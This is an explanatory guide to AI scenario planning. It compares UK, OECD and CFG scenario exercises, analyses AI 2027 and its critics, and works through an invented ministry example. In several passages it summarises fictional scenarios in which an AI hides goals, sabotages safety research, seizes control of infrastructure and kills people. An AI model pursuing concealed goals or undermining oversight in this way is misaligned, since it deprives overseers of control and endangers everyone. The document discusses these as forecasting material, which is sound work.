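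Checking only pairs of values can also miss contradictions among three. Suppose that computing power grows slowly, nobody finds better algorithms, and AI progresses rapidly. Any two of these can be true together, since rapid progress can come from better algorithms when computing power is short, or from more computing power when algorithms don't improve. But all three can't be true, because the rapid progress would have no source. Checking every triplet as well would catch this, but would require 15,000 more judgements for ten uncertainties with five values each.

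The method is useful because it turns up combinations nobody would have proposed and, if the analysts keep notes, leaves a record of why they rejected each of the others. It typically fails when a doubtful judgement about one pair eliminates a whole class of futures and nobody reviews that judgement.

### The UK's first set

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes a 2023 exercise that combined morphological analysis with workshops. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed, in the workshops or as reviewers.

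The organisers first set aside the developments they considered fairly certain. They expected the most advanced models to keep improving, a few companies to stay in or near the lead, existing harms to get worse, and machine learning to spread further through everyday services. These developments served as Wack's predetermined elements and formed the background to every scenario.

The organisers then drew up 27 smaller uncertainties from research and workshops and clustered them into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. They gave each of the five two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. They called this an unrealistic simplification, made only to limit the number of combinations, and they brought the detail back at the end.

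The organisers checked every pair of outcomes from different uncertainties, which makes 40 pairs for five uncertainties with two outcomes each. They then removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Excluding a few pairs can be enough to reduce the number this far. For example, if five uncertainties are listed in order and no two neighbours can both be at their high end, excluding those four pairs reduces 32 combinations to 13.

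Experts then voted to help choose the final five scenarios, aiming for a diverse and interesting set. Those criteria suit an exercise meant to stretch people's thinking, but they don't measure likelihood, so a plausible but dull future could be voted out. The organisers had also decided against any largely favourable scenario, because they were leaving out new government action and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require some.

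The five scenarios were called Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI Disrupts the Workforce, AI "Wild West", Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, and AI Disappoints. The organisers worked fast to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and they acknowledged that they might have missed evidence and that parts of the scenarios could soon become outdated.

A more basic fault was that some of the axes combined several things. At the high end of "use", AI was part of daily life, businesses were open about where they used it, the authorities asked for the public's views, and people felt positive about it. At the low end, all of these were reversed, so a country where everyone uses AI and resents it had no proper place on the axis. A planner can catch this by asking, for each end of an axis, whether part of the description could be true without the rest.

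### What had to change by 2026

The second edition, published in June 2026, judged that the old uncertainties still covered the main questions. Its changes mostly separated issues that had been grouped together. It split labour displacement from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. It also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power and data, from ownership and access to capability, where they have their most direct effect.

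An error in the first set of scenarios shows why it mattered to separate job losses from adoption. The scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce had an adoption score of only 3 out of 5. The second edition raised it to 5 because job losses would become widespread only after a great many firms had adopted AI. Consistency checks compare one uncertainty with another, so they could not have caught this conflict while job losses were counted as part of adoption.

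The team rewrote all the evidence and gave each uncertainty a five-point scale, with the plausible extremes for 2030 at either end. So a 1 for capability still means systems well ahead of those of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. They then grouped the scenarios by whether progress in capability slows, continues or takes off.

| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
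|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and good systems are cheap and open. A high score for security means that AI acts as intended and misuse is limited. The scores are less precise than they appear, since Slow Burn has a 3 for access in its own chapter but a 2 in the annex that explains the changes.

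Four of the five scenarios are based on earlier ones. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn, because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities took longer to arrive. The Wild West became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1 to mark it as a slowdown. Take-Off absorbed Unpredictable Advanced AI, and its safety score fell from 4 to 1, because a 4 was hard to reconcile with a leading system that has acquired concealed goals and controls critical infrastructure.

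Augmented Growth is a new scenario in which AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment holds steady and the economy booms. It was added to balance risks with opportunities, which in effect corrects the 2023 decision to leave out anything largely favourable. It also shows why a consistency check needs to consider the order of events. Serious AI accidents and excellent security look incompatible if they are imagined happening at the same time, but in Augmented Growth the accidents come first and frighten governments into agreeing on standards.

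The best feature of the revised set is that two pairs of scenarios share the same capability score. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, for example, begin with almost identical technology, but in Transformation Economy unemployment reaches the level of a recession and much of the profit goes abroad. The contrast makes it clear that capability alone does not decide what happens to a country. The cause of the difference is harder to identify because all five other scores differ too. Adoption moves only from 4 to 5, so the difference in employment must come mostly from something else, and the narratives suggest that it is whether firms use AI to assist their staff or to replace them. To isolate that cause, a department would have to write a sixth scenario that changed nothing else.

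A set of only five scenarios also leaves gaps. On a grid of capability and adoption, no scenario combines highly capable AI with low adoption, since every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. And because progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one, a hasty reader may mistake the set for a forecast of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, although the paper deliberately gives no likelihoods.

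### Grouping by speed

A planner can also define the scenarios by the speed of progress alone. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) did this for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, with four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They reviewed research, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics from four continents. A larger OECD expert group reviewed the results.

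Each scenario includes AI's scores on the nine OECD ability scales. If progress stalls, no score changes. If it slows, four rise by one level. If it continues, all nine rise, and problem solving and critical thinking rise by two levels. If it accelerates, the seven cognitive scales, including vision, reach human level, while the two physical ones stop just short. Each scenario also has a historical parallel to make it easier to picture. The parallel for a stall is passenger aircraft, which became rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and have cruised at about 500 knots ever since.

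Scenarios of this type are easy to explain, and planners can compare them directly with measured trends. The basic versions assume that all abilities keep advancing at roughly their present relative rates, so Hobbs and colleagues added two variants to each. In Forgetful AI, progress continues except in memory and learning. This variant also lowers the scores for dealing with people, which a system does worse if it cannot remember them, and for solving hard problems, which it does worse if it cannot retain what it discovers. In Digital-Only AI, vision and the physical abilities lag behind the rest. This variant suits the ministry, whose end state excludes physical work.

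But what "continues" means depends on the starting date, and in AI a starting point soon goes out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. In their stalled scenario, the best systems of 2030 have a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a person four hours. The paper came out in February 2026, the same month METR's estimate for the best model reached 12 hours.

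The faster scenarios have the same problem. "Continues" extends a trend in which the software horizon doubles about every seven months, and in "accelerates" each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Starting from seven months, eight doublings under "accelerates" would take about 40 months. At a steady four months each, which is close to most recent estimates, they would take 32. If the recent pace simply continued, progress would therefore be faster for several years than in "accelerates". Anyone who borrows these scenarios should keep the descriptions but replace the numbers.

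The other typical failure is to build scenarios that differ only in the speed of progress. The four scenarios do not vary by who owns the systems, what people do with them or whether governments get on. Hobbs and colleagues discuss such factors as influences on progress and point out that rapid progress could coincide with slow adoption, but they do not include a scenario for that combination. A planner who needs one has to add at least one more uncertainty, as in the UK scenarios, where more than one falls under a single trajectory.

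### What the cuts leave out

In its work from August 2024 to April 2025, CFG treated each of its nine factors as a precisely defined yes-or-no question. AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast. An international safety agreement counts if at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt binding limits.

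Nine such questions give 512 combinations. CFG's staff tested pairs and triplets and discarded what they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten types, which eventually led to five published scenarios. A group of outside experts commented in structured rounds.

CFG explains why it cut several scenarios. It left out one in which powerful open models do not lead to large-scale misuse, because misuse mattered more to policymakers and CFG wanted fewer scenarios. It says it did not cut this future for being unlikely. The decision is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the finished set could easily conclude that open models always end in disaster.

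CFG also removed a scenario in which the United States and China enter an arms race without automated AI research. It reasoned that AI would probably not become such an urgent security matter unless it was rapidly improving itself. The UK's Open Frontier scenario is close to the one CFG removed. In it, progress has slowed and AI research is not fully automated, yet two blocs confront each other, state cyberattacks are escalating, and conflict in East Asia restricts the supply of chips. Either one of the two teams has misjudged what is plausible, or they mean different things by an arms race.

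A third cut rests on an unstated assumption that America leads. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of all its competitors, with a narrow American lead, under which the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but if it is Chinese, both are true by CFG's own definitions.

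CFG describes a fourth exclusion, which concerns whether developers can make advanced systems share their goals. Together, the four exclusions would reduce 512 combinations to 210. There may have been others, but CFG got from hundreds of combinations to ten types mainly through discussion. People therefore chose among candidates that the formal method had generated, much as they did in the British vote, though this doesn't discredit the result.

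| Exercise | What varies | How the organisers narrowed it | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Five uncertainties with two ends each | Consistency checks took 32 to 13, then a vote | Over 70 experts | Five scenarios |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Six uncertainties on five-point scales | Revision of the first set with new evidence | 13 government bodies in workshops, 16 named outside experts | Five scenarios on three trajectories |
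| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of progress, scored on nine abilities | Research review, interviews and extrapolation | Nine interviewees and an expert group | Four scenarios, eight variants |
| CFG | Nine yes-or-no factors | Pairs and triplets from 512, then grouping | Staff, senior fellows and outside experts | About ten types, then five scenarios |

Agreement among these exercises is not independent confirmation, because they are connected. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is among the outside experts thanked in the UK's second edition. The UK's AI Security Institute helped produce that edition, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees. CFG cited the British use of morphological analysis in support of its own choice of method. The disagreements, such as the one over an arms race, are more useful to a planner because they show which assumptions are still in dispute.

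### The ministry's 24 combinations

The officials in the invented example give each of their four uncertainties a set of definite possible values, all judged at the end of 2032. The values in each set have to cover every case without overlapping.

- **Progress** has taken off if AI leads most of the AI research at a top company. It has continued if that has not happened but a system has reached the ministry's end state. Otherwise it has slowed.
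- **The source of progress** is a new method if the best systems depend on something nobody had shown to work at scale in 2027. Otherwise it is present methods.
- **Adoption** is high if at least a quarter of the ministry's grant-holders have replaced a research post with AI, which is the threshold the team has already set for transformation. Below that it is low.
- **Cooperation** is high if the leading AI countries accept one another's safety tests, and low if they don't.

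The label "slowed" is slightly misleading, since it would also cover steady progress that fell just short of the end state. The officials accept this because their plans depend on whether the system exists.

Progress has three possible values and the other three factors have two each, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The team first excludes the four that pair "slowed" with "new method", reasoning that a method good enough to take over would have sped up progress. This leaves 20.

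One official objects that a new method could appear after several flat years and take over in 2032, too late to change the overall result. The UK's Slow Burn describes a related danger, that a slowdown may lead developers to look for new designs and leave institutions unprepared when one suddenly works. The combination the official describes is possible, but the team leaves it out because that world would look like any other slow one until almost the end of the period. The team records in its notes that it cut the combination for convenience, not because it was impossible, and adds a late discovery to the end of one of the slow scenarios.

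The next proposal is to exclude the combination of "taken off" and "low adoption", which would leave 16. One reason is that employers would find it hard to resist systems that outperform experts and cost less than a salary, and any who did could lose to competitors that used them. Very capable AI might also help organisations to install it. The UK's Take-Off assumes much the same, with rival states and businesses both in a hurry.

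But the Government Office for Science warns that high capability could coexist with lower adoption, especially if access is tightly restricted or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers hold. Its high-adoption scenarios require five conditions to hold at once. AI must be much cheaper than people, employers must have strong reasons to use it, the country must keep its access to foreign models, organisations must change how they work, and neither regulation nor a public backlash can stop adoption. As an illustration, if each condition independently had an 85 per cent chance, all five would hold only 44 per cent of the time. In reality the conditions are connected, and very capable AI would make some of them more likely, but that does not show that all five must hold.

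In 2026, AI already outperformed experts in certain fields, but only about a quarter of UK firms used it, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

Timing makes the cut still harder to defend. If AI began to lead AI research in 2031, grant-holders would have perhaps a year to reorganise before the team took its measurement, and possibly less, because access could be delayed. In Take-Off, the American government has the best systems to itself at first, a few close allies get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. The proposed cut would also have removed the ministry's own earlier story of rapid progress and low adoption, in which a company keeps its best system for its own research for eighteen months.

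The officials reject the cut and keep all 20 combinations. Anyone who writes a scenario for one of the four restored combinations has to explain what limits adoption, because restricted access, a law and a boycott would each call for a different response from the ministry.

Twenty is still too many, and there are 15,504 ways to choose five of them. The team decides not to vote. It sets two rules instead: any two scenarios must differ in at least two of the four uncertainties, and every value must appear at least once. One set that satisfies both is:

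| Scenario | Progress | Source | Adoption | Cooperation | What the ministry would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Slowed | Present methods | Low | High | Useful assistants, well tested, that replace few people |
| Everyday Tools | Slowed | Present methods | High | Low | Modest systems in every laboratory, from rival suppliers with rival standards |
| Steady Climb | Continued | Present methods | High | High | Month-long projects for sale, with people still directing AI research |
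| Locked Door | Taken off | Present methods | Low | Low | A foreign system far ahead of anything its researchers can use |
| Second Invention | Taken off | New method | High | High | A sudden advance from an unexpected direction, shared quickly |

Fifteen combinations go unused. The most serious omission is a takeoff from present methods with high adoption and low cooperation, roughly the UK's Take-Off scenario. The team's rules exclude it from the set because it differs from Locked Door only in adoption and from Everyday Tools only in progress. The officials keep their five scenarios and put Take-Off at the top of a reserve list, to use if the minister asks about an arms race or if the evidence starts to support it.

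## Writing one path in detail

Each of the ministry's five scenarios fits into one row of a table. In Locked Door, for example, a foreign AI system is far ahead of anything the country's researchers can use. A row is enough to compare plans, but it doesn't show when the minister would learn of the system, who would tell her, or whether she would still have time to act. To answer those questions, somebody has to write the scenario out with dates.

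The best-known dated path for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI agents speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027, and by the end of that year OpenBrain has gone from automating its programming to building superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings. CFG instead wrote five scenarios, each with two endings.

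### What a single path can reveal

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained its purpose in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Many people said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked through how it would happen. He and his co-authors wanted a story specific enough that a critic could point to one event and say it would go differently.

Writing in detail also exposed a problem. The authors tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but they could not find a believable way for the United States and China to give each other that much time. In a one-paragraph scenario, they could have simply written that the two countries agreed to slow down. Such an agreement may still be possible, since the failure shows only that these authors couldn't reach one from their own starting point.

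They later wrote a longer slowdown in their 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, by assuming that the American government behaves as they hope it will. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain in their summary of an interview with the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, that the scenario is a proposal and not a prediction. A planner can write either type of path but has to tell readers which type it is.

Writing one path in detail takes a lot of work. AI 2027 took more than a year, with two and later three people on it full time. That effort is hard to justify unless the order and timing of events affect what the client should do.

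### How to draft it

The writer first sets out the starting facts, each with a date and a source. AI 2027 started from figures such as the computing power used to train GPT-4 and the test scores of the AI agents on sale in early 2025.

The next step is to write the scenario one period at a time. The AI Futures Project, which was not aiming at a particular ending, wrote as far as mid-2025, then the following period, and so on until the story ended. It then threw the whole draft away and started again. The periods in its scenario last about four months each in 2026 and one month each from January 2027, when events speed up. Writing forwards is a good check on working backwards because it shows whether anyone would have a reason to take each step.

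Every important change needs a cause. In AI 2027, export controls leave China with about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, so its best company falls six months behind. China's spies therefore plan to steal OpenBrain's model. They can probably do this only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security, so China's leaders have to choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one. A writer can test a link like this by removing the cause and checking whether the event still makes sense. If China could buy all the chips it wanted, it would have much less reason to risk the theft.

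The writer should then state what an observer would see, in terms that anyone could check. The main text of AI 2027 describes the agents of mid-2025 as impressive in theory but unreliable, which could hardly turn out false. In the footnotes, however, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that these agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which an existing agent scored 38 per cent and a typical skilled person 70. Planners can also work out what they would see if someone else's prediction were on track. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out what would have to happen along the way for that to be likely, and put the chance at about 6 per cent.

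A path should branch only where identifiable people could really choose differently. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best system is sabotaging safety research. Somebody leaks the evidence, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to carry on, with China only a few months behind. If they carry on, the AI gains control of nearly everything and kills almost everyone in 2030. If they slow down, they switch to a safer way of building AI, which works, though they never have time to be sure of it. AI 2027 added the second ending later, partly because a single ending would have suggested too much certainty.

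Outsiders should criticize the draft before publication. About 25 tabletop exercises informed AI 2027, and more than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to be more engaging, and Lifland credits him with much of its success.

Some details in AI 2027 were considered more carefully than others, though good prose hides the difference. Lifland puts the chance that the AI would acquire the specific goals described at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He said he and his co-authors hadn't thought much about why it waits until 2030 to kill people, and he puts the chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone at less than half. AI 2027 does warn that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that the events of 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster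 or slower. A planner could go further and mark whether each paragraph is based on measurement, argument or only the writer's choice.

### The most likely year was not the median

The title of AI 2027 misled many readers. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the mode of its authors' forecasts for AGI, or the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

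Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 16 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the other 42 per cent split between later years and never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030.

A writer who always picks the most likely next event will tend to produce a fast story. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives a hypothetical example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30 per cent chance of happening. The writer would leave out all three, but if they are independent, there is a 66 per cent chance of at least one. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a similar point in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, describing AI 2027 as a story about how things could plausibly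 go fast. Lifland now thinks the scenario should probably have included more strange events, although critics would have seized on each one.

Another reason is that dates are hard to move once a story depends on them. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024 and had moved to 2028 by February 2025. Lifland said shifting the takeoff by a year, or making it twice as long, would have taken a lot of rewriting, so they left it unchanged. They could easily update the figures for computing power. Planners can avoid some of this rewriting by numbering the months in early drafts and adding calendar dates at the end.

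The first footnote explained that the scenario showed roughly the mode, but the opening called it a "best guess", so the misreading was understandable. The project added a clearer note in November 2025. After it released a new forecasting model the next month, newspapers including the Guardian and the Independent still compared the old mode with the new model's median-based output, and mistook Lifland's numbers for Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the proper comparison, between each forecaster's own medians. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035.

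### The 2021 essay

AI 2027 owed some of its authority to an earlier successful forecast. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of AI from 2022 to 2026. He foresaw the rise of chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and the use of more computing power for each answer. He also predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

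His timing was less accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he expected the chip controls in mid-2024 and AI victories over people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that did not happen.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the original essay's predictions: 19 were entirely correct, 9 were partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 were wrong. The share that was entirely correct fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to five out of ten for 2023 and seven out of sixteen for 2024. That is an impressive record for one person writing about a fast-moving field, but it is weaker evidence for the method, because people remember the essay largely for how well it did. Jan Kulveit, a sceptic, accepted a bet in which he would lose $800 if AI 2027 proved as accurate as the earlier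 essay by April 2028, and win only $100 if it didn't.

### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a "pace of progress" for each measurable prediction, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. As a rough example, the leading company was valued at $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after six months, so by this simple calculation the pace was about a third.

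| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85 per cent by mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors grouped 15 predictions into categories, averaged within each category and then combined the categories. This gave about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. They rejected that method because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider a less direct sign of progress than what AI can do.

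They then recalculated the dates. AI 2027 put the takeoff between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By mid-2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 per cent of the scenario's.

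The authors chose what to count and how to weigh it, which calls for caution, but they published the spreadsheet and used the less flattering average. Two of the grades show how much depends on judgement. Time horizons moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the authors' 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research scored badly mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much it was already helping in early 2025, not because progress since then had been slow, as one of them explained in a reply on Second Thoughts. Starting facts therefore need sources, because nobody can tell how far the world has moved from a starting number that was wrong.

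Most of the predictions in words were on pace too, but the authors admit that some described what was already true when they published.

A good grade for 2025 is also weak evidence about the takeoff, because the scenario's early years mostly extend existing trends. The faster progress it predicts has only begun to be tested. On a typical path at AI 2027's speed, the 80 per cent time horizon reaches about three working weeks by the end of 2026. To get there from the 3.1 hours that the ministry team uses for May, it would have to double about every six weeks, far faster than any of the measured trends.

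### The critics

Steve Newman's criticism of the takeoff speed is the most important one. The scenario estimates that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years of research without AI's help, yet has it happen in about one. Newman put the necessary acceleration at around 250 times. He applied Amdahl's law, under which automating 90 per cent of research makes it at most ten times as fast. For research to go 250 times as fast, the work that AI can't speed up must be less than 0.4 per cent of the total. Newman expected at least one bottleneck to be larger than that.

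In a reply that the AI Futures Project endorsed, Ryan Greenblatt argued that once AI systems are better than the best human researchers at everything, none of the work requires people. The limit would then be computing power for experiments, and better researchers waste less of it. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as efficiently as the median employee. An AI that surpassed the best employee by the same factor would be a hundred times as efficient as the median. Greenblatt's own figure for AI was higher, at a hundred times as efficient as the best employee.

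This reply answers Newman's objection as he stated it, but the scenario then relies on extrapolating far beyond the ability of any human researcher. That extrapolation is probably the weakest part of AI 2027. In 2026 Lifland said that hardly anyone had publicly studied how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments, although he considers it the most important factor in a fast takeoff.

Other critics thought that outside economic pressures would slow AI development. Azeem Azhar calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced data centre by 15 to 17 per cent. The authors replied that the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. This reply is convincing, because six weeks of growth at that rate makes up for a 17 per cent loss. Anton Leicht raised a more serious problem. AI companies need successful products to keep attracting investment, but serving customers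 uses computing power that research needs. The authors answered that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for the single year that the takeoff lasts. That answer works only if the takeoff is that short, which brings the argument back to Newman's criticism.

Harms doubted that one company would be clearly ahead. The authors replied that most industries have a leader and that, during a takeoff, even a small lead in time would become a large gap in ability. Their own grading has since supported Harms on the size of the lead, but it doesn't settle whether a lead of a month or two would be enough to produce that gap.

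Wei Dai asked why the dangerous AI does nothing when OpenBrain's staff catch it, since it could probably tell it had been caught. Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He suggested that the AI might be much better at research than at office politics, or that the committee might act before the AI found out. He added that anyone who rejected those explanations could treat the objection as a reason to doubt the slowdown ending. This is a sensible way to handle a plot hole because it shows readers which part of the scenario the plot hole weakens.

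Peter Johnson and the blogger titotal criticised the forecasting model behind the dates. Johnson complained that its accelerating trend would produce AGI within a few years even from an absurdly low starting point. The authors conceded that they had implemented the trend crudely. Lifland accepted some of titotal's technical points but did not accept that such forecasts have little value. According to Lifland, the published forecasts of timelines and takeoff mostly explained the authors' reasoning and were not used to generate the plot, so correcting the model did not change the plot.

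### A path with slower diffusion

The best-known rival to AI 2027, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is an essay rather than a dated story. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They argue that advances in methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations each have their own speed limits. For example, a hospital can't let a system learn by making mistakes that harm patients. They expect many jobs to shift towards directing and supervising AI, and think people can keep control of it without matching its intelligence.

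High test scores are consistent with both accounts, so they aren't evidence for one over the other. The accounts differ most over whether research inside one company can advance quickly while the rest of the economy changes slowly. AI 2027 depends little on diffusion, because its takeoff happens before most people have access to the systems. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could answer, as Newman did, that some parts of AI research also can't be sped up. The AI Futures Project responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* and later published a piece on the common ground between the two views.

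The rival account is most useful to a planner as a second version of the same months. If the events that matter happen in both versions, the plan doesn't depend on which account is right.

### Six months in the ministry's path

In the invented example, the team chooses Locked Door for its detailed path because timing matters most there. The officials allow one page for each of the eleven half-years from mid-2027 to the end of 2032, and plan to write everything twice.

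By the end of 2029 in this path, AI leads most of the research at Northgate, a fictional American company. In the first draft, the ministry learns of this in spring 2030 from a sudden increase in Northgate's patents. One official points out that patent offices normally keep applications secret for 18 months, so the ministry would have heard nothing until late 2031. The second draft reads:

> **January to June 2030.** Northgate keeps its newest system for its own research, because every chip that serves customers is one fewer for experiments. The model it sells dates from June 2029 and gets cheaper but no better. The new system designs battery materials faster than Northgate can test them, and the company has no laboratory robots good enough for the work, so from January it books contract laboratories in six countries. University chemists here now wait eight weeks for tests instead of three.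 In March the American government forbids companies to offer such systems abroad without a licence, because it fears that rivals will copy them. Two large allies get licences quickly because they make equipment that American chip factories need. In April a chemistry professor complains to the ministry about the waiting times. The officials who handle her letter don't work with those who follow AI, so nobody connects it with the new American rule until June. The minister then asks Northgate for access. The company refers her to the licensing office, but her country has nothing to offer in exchange for a licence.

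The team adds three predictions that someone could check on 30 June 2030. Northgate will not have released a better model for a year. Average waiting times at the country's four largest contract laboratories will have at least doubled since January. The American government will have published a licensing rule for foreign access to advanced AI. In a version based on *AI as Normal Technology*, new models would keep appearing every few months, and the laboratories would be no busier than usual.

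The minister can already see from this page that, to have access in June, she would have needed an agreement before March, while she was still an ordinary customer. The proposed computing centre would not have helped, because the country would have had the chips but not the model.

The officials mark Northgate's year of secrecy as the weakest step in the path. The AI Futures Project expected a lead of three to nine months but found one of at most two. If a rival were that close, it could start selling a similar system in the spring. Northgate would then lose customers by waiting, and the minister could rent the rival's system before the licensing rule took effect. One official suggests moving the rule back to the autumn and applying it to every American company, so that the secrecy no longer depends on Northgate. Another objects that the government would then have to discover the system,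 agree on a policy and publish it within about six weeks. They leave the secrecy as it is and write the objection in the margin.

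## Attaching probabilities, and what scenarios do to judgement

In the invented example, the minister reads the page on early 2030 from the Locked Door path and asks how likely it is. The officials have no number to give her. They have spent weeks on Northgate's chips, the contract laboratories and the American licensing rule, and all six now find the story more believable than when it was one row in a table. But the path is less likely than the row, because the row covers every way the country could be shut out, while the path also requires the busy laboratories, the professor's letter and a rule in March.

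### Whether to give numbers at all

The Government Office for Science did not assign likelihoods to its five UK scenarios for 2030. It regards scenarios as a tool for deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and says that neither more data nor calculation can resolve this uncertainty. It also says that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future will contain elements of each and might begin as one and turn into another.

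The overlap makes it hard to assign probabilities to the scenarios. If 2030 could resemble both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, nobody could say afterwards which had happened, and the five probabilities would not have to add up to 100 per cent. A department could assign probabilities to the three levels of capability on which the UK scenarios rest, rather than to the narratives. With slightly sharper definitions, only one of these levels could apply at the end of 2030.

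The argument from deep uncertainty is weaker, because a probability need not come from a long record of similar events. It can be a measure of how strongly somebody expects something. A minister who pays for a testing unit instead of doctoral places is acting on such an expectation, whether or not she has written it down. If she writes it down as a probability, other people can challenge it and later score it against what happened.

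AI forecasts have not been accurate enough so far to justify precise probabilities. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress run by Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, in which the combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. On a different set of AI questions, the platform's yes-or-no forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.25. Forecasts of that quality might distinguish a 5 per cent future from a 40 per cent one, but they are not reliable enough to distinguish 25 per cent from 30.

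Sarma and colleagues argue that AI planners should follow the example of defence planners, and that preparing for the harder scenarios often produces tools that also work in the easier ones. This is true of the ministry's testing unit, which would be useful in nearly every future, but less true of the computing centre, because money spent on chips can't be spent on anything else. For that decision, the minister does need to know roughly what to expect. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, such as how the expected dates would change under a different investment policy. These would help her more than a single date because they estimate the effect of something she can choose.

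Planners can also use likelihoods before they write any scenarios. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts on 14 uncertain factors with 47 possible values between them, which combine in 15,116,544 ways. The researchers then used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best matched clusters in the experts' answers. Scenarios chosen this way reflect what experts expect, including any mistake that most of them share.

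### Ten likely steps, one unlikely story

Suppose a path has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With twenty such steps, it is about 12 per cent.

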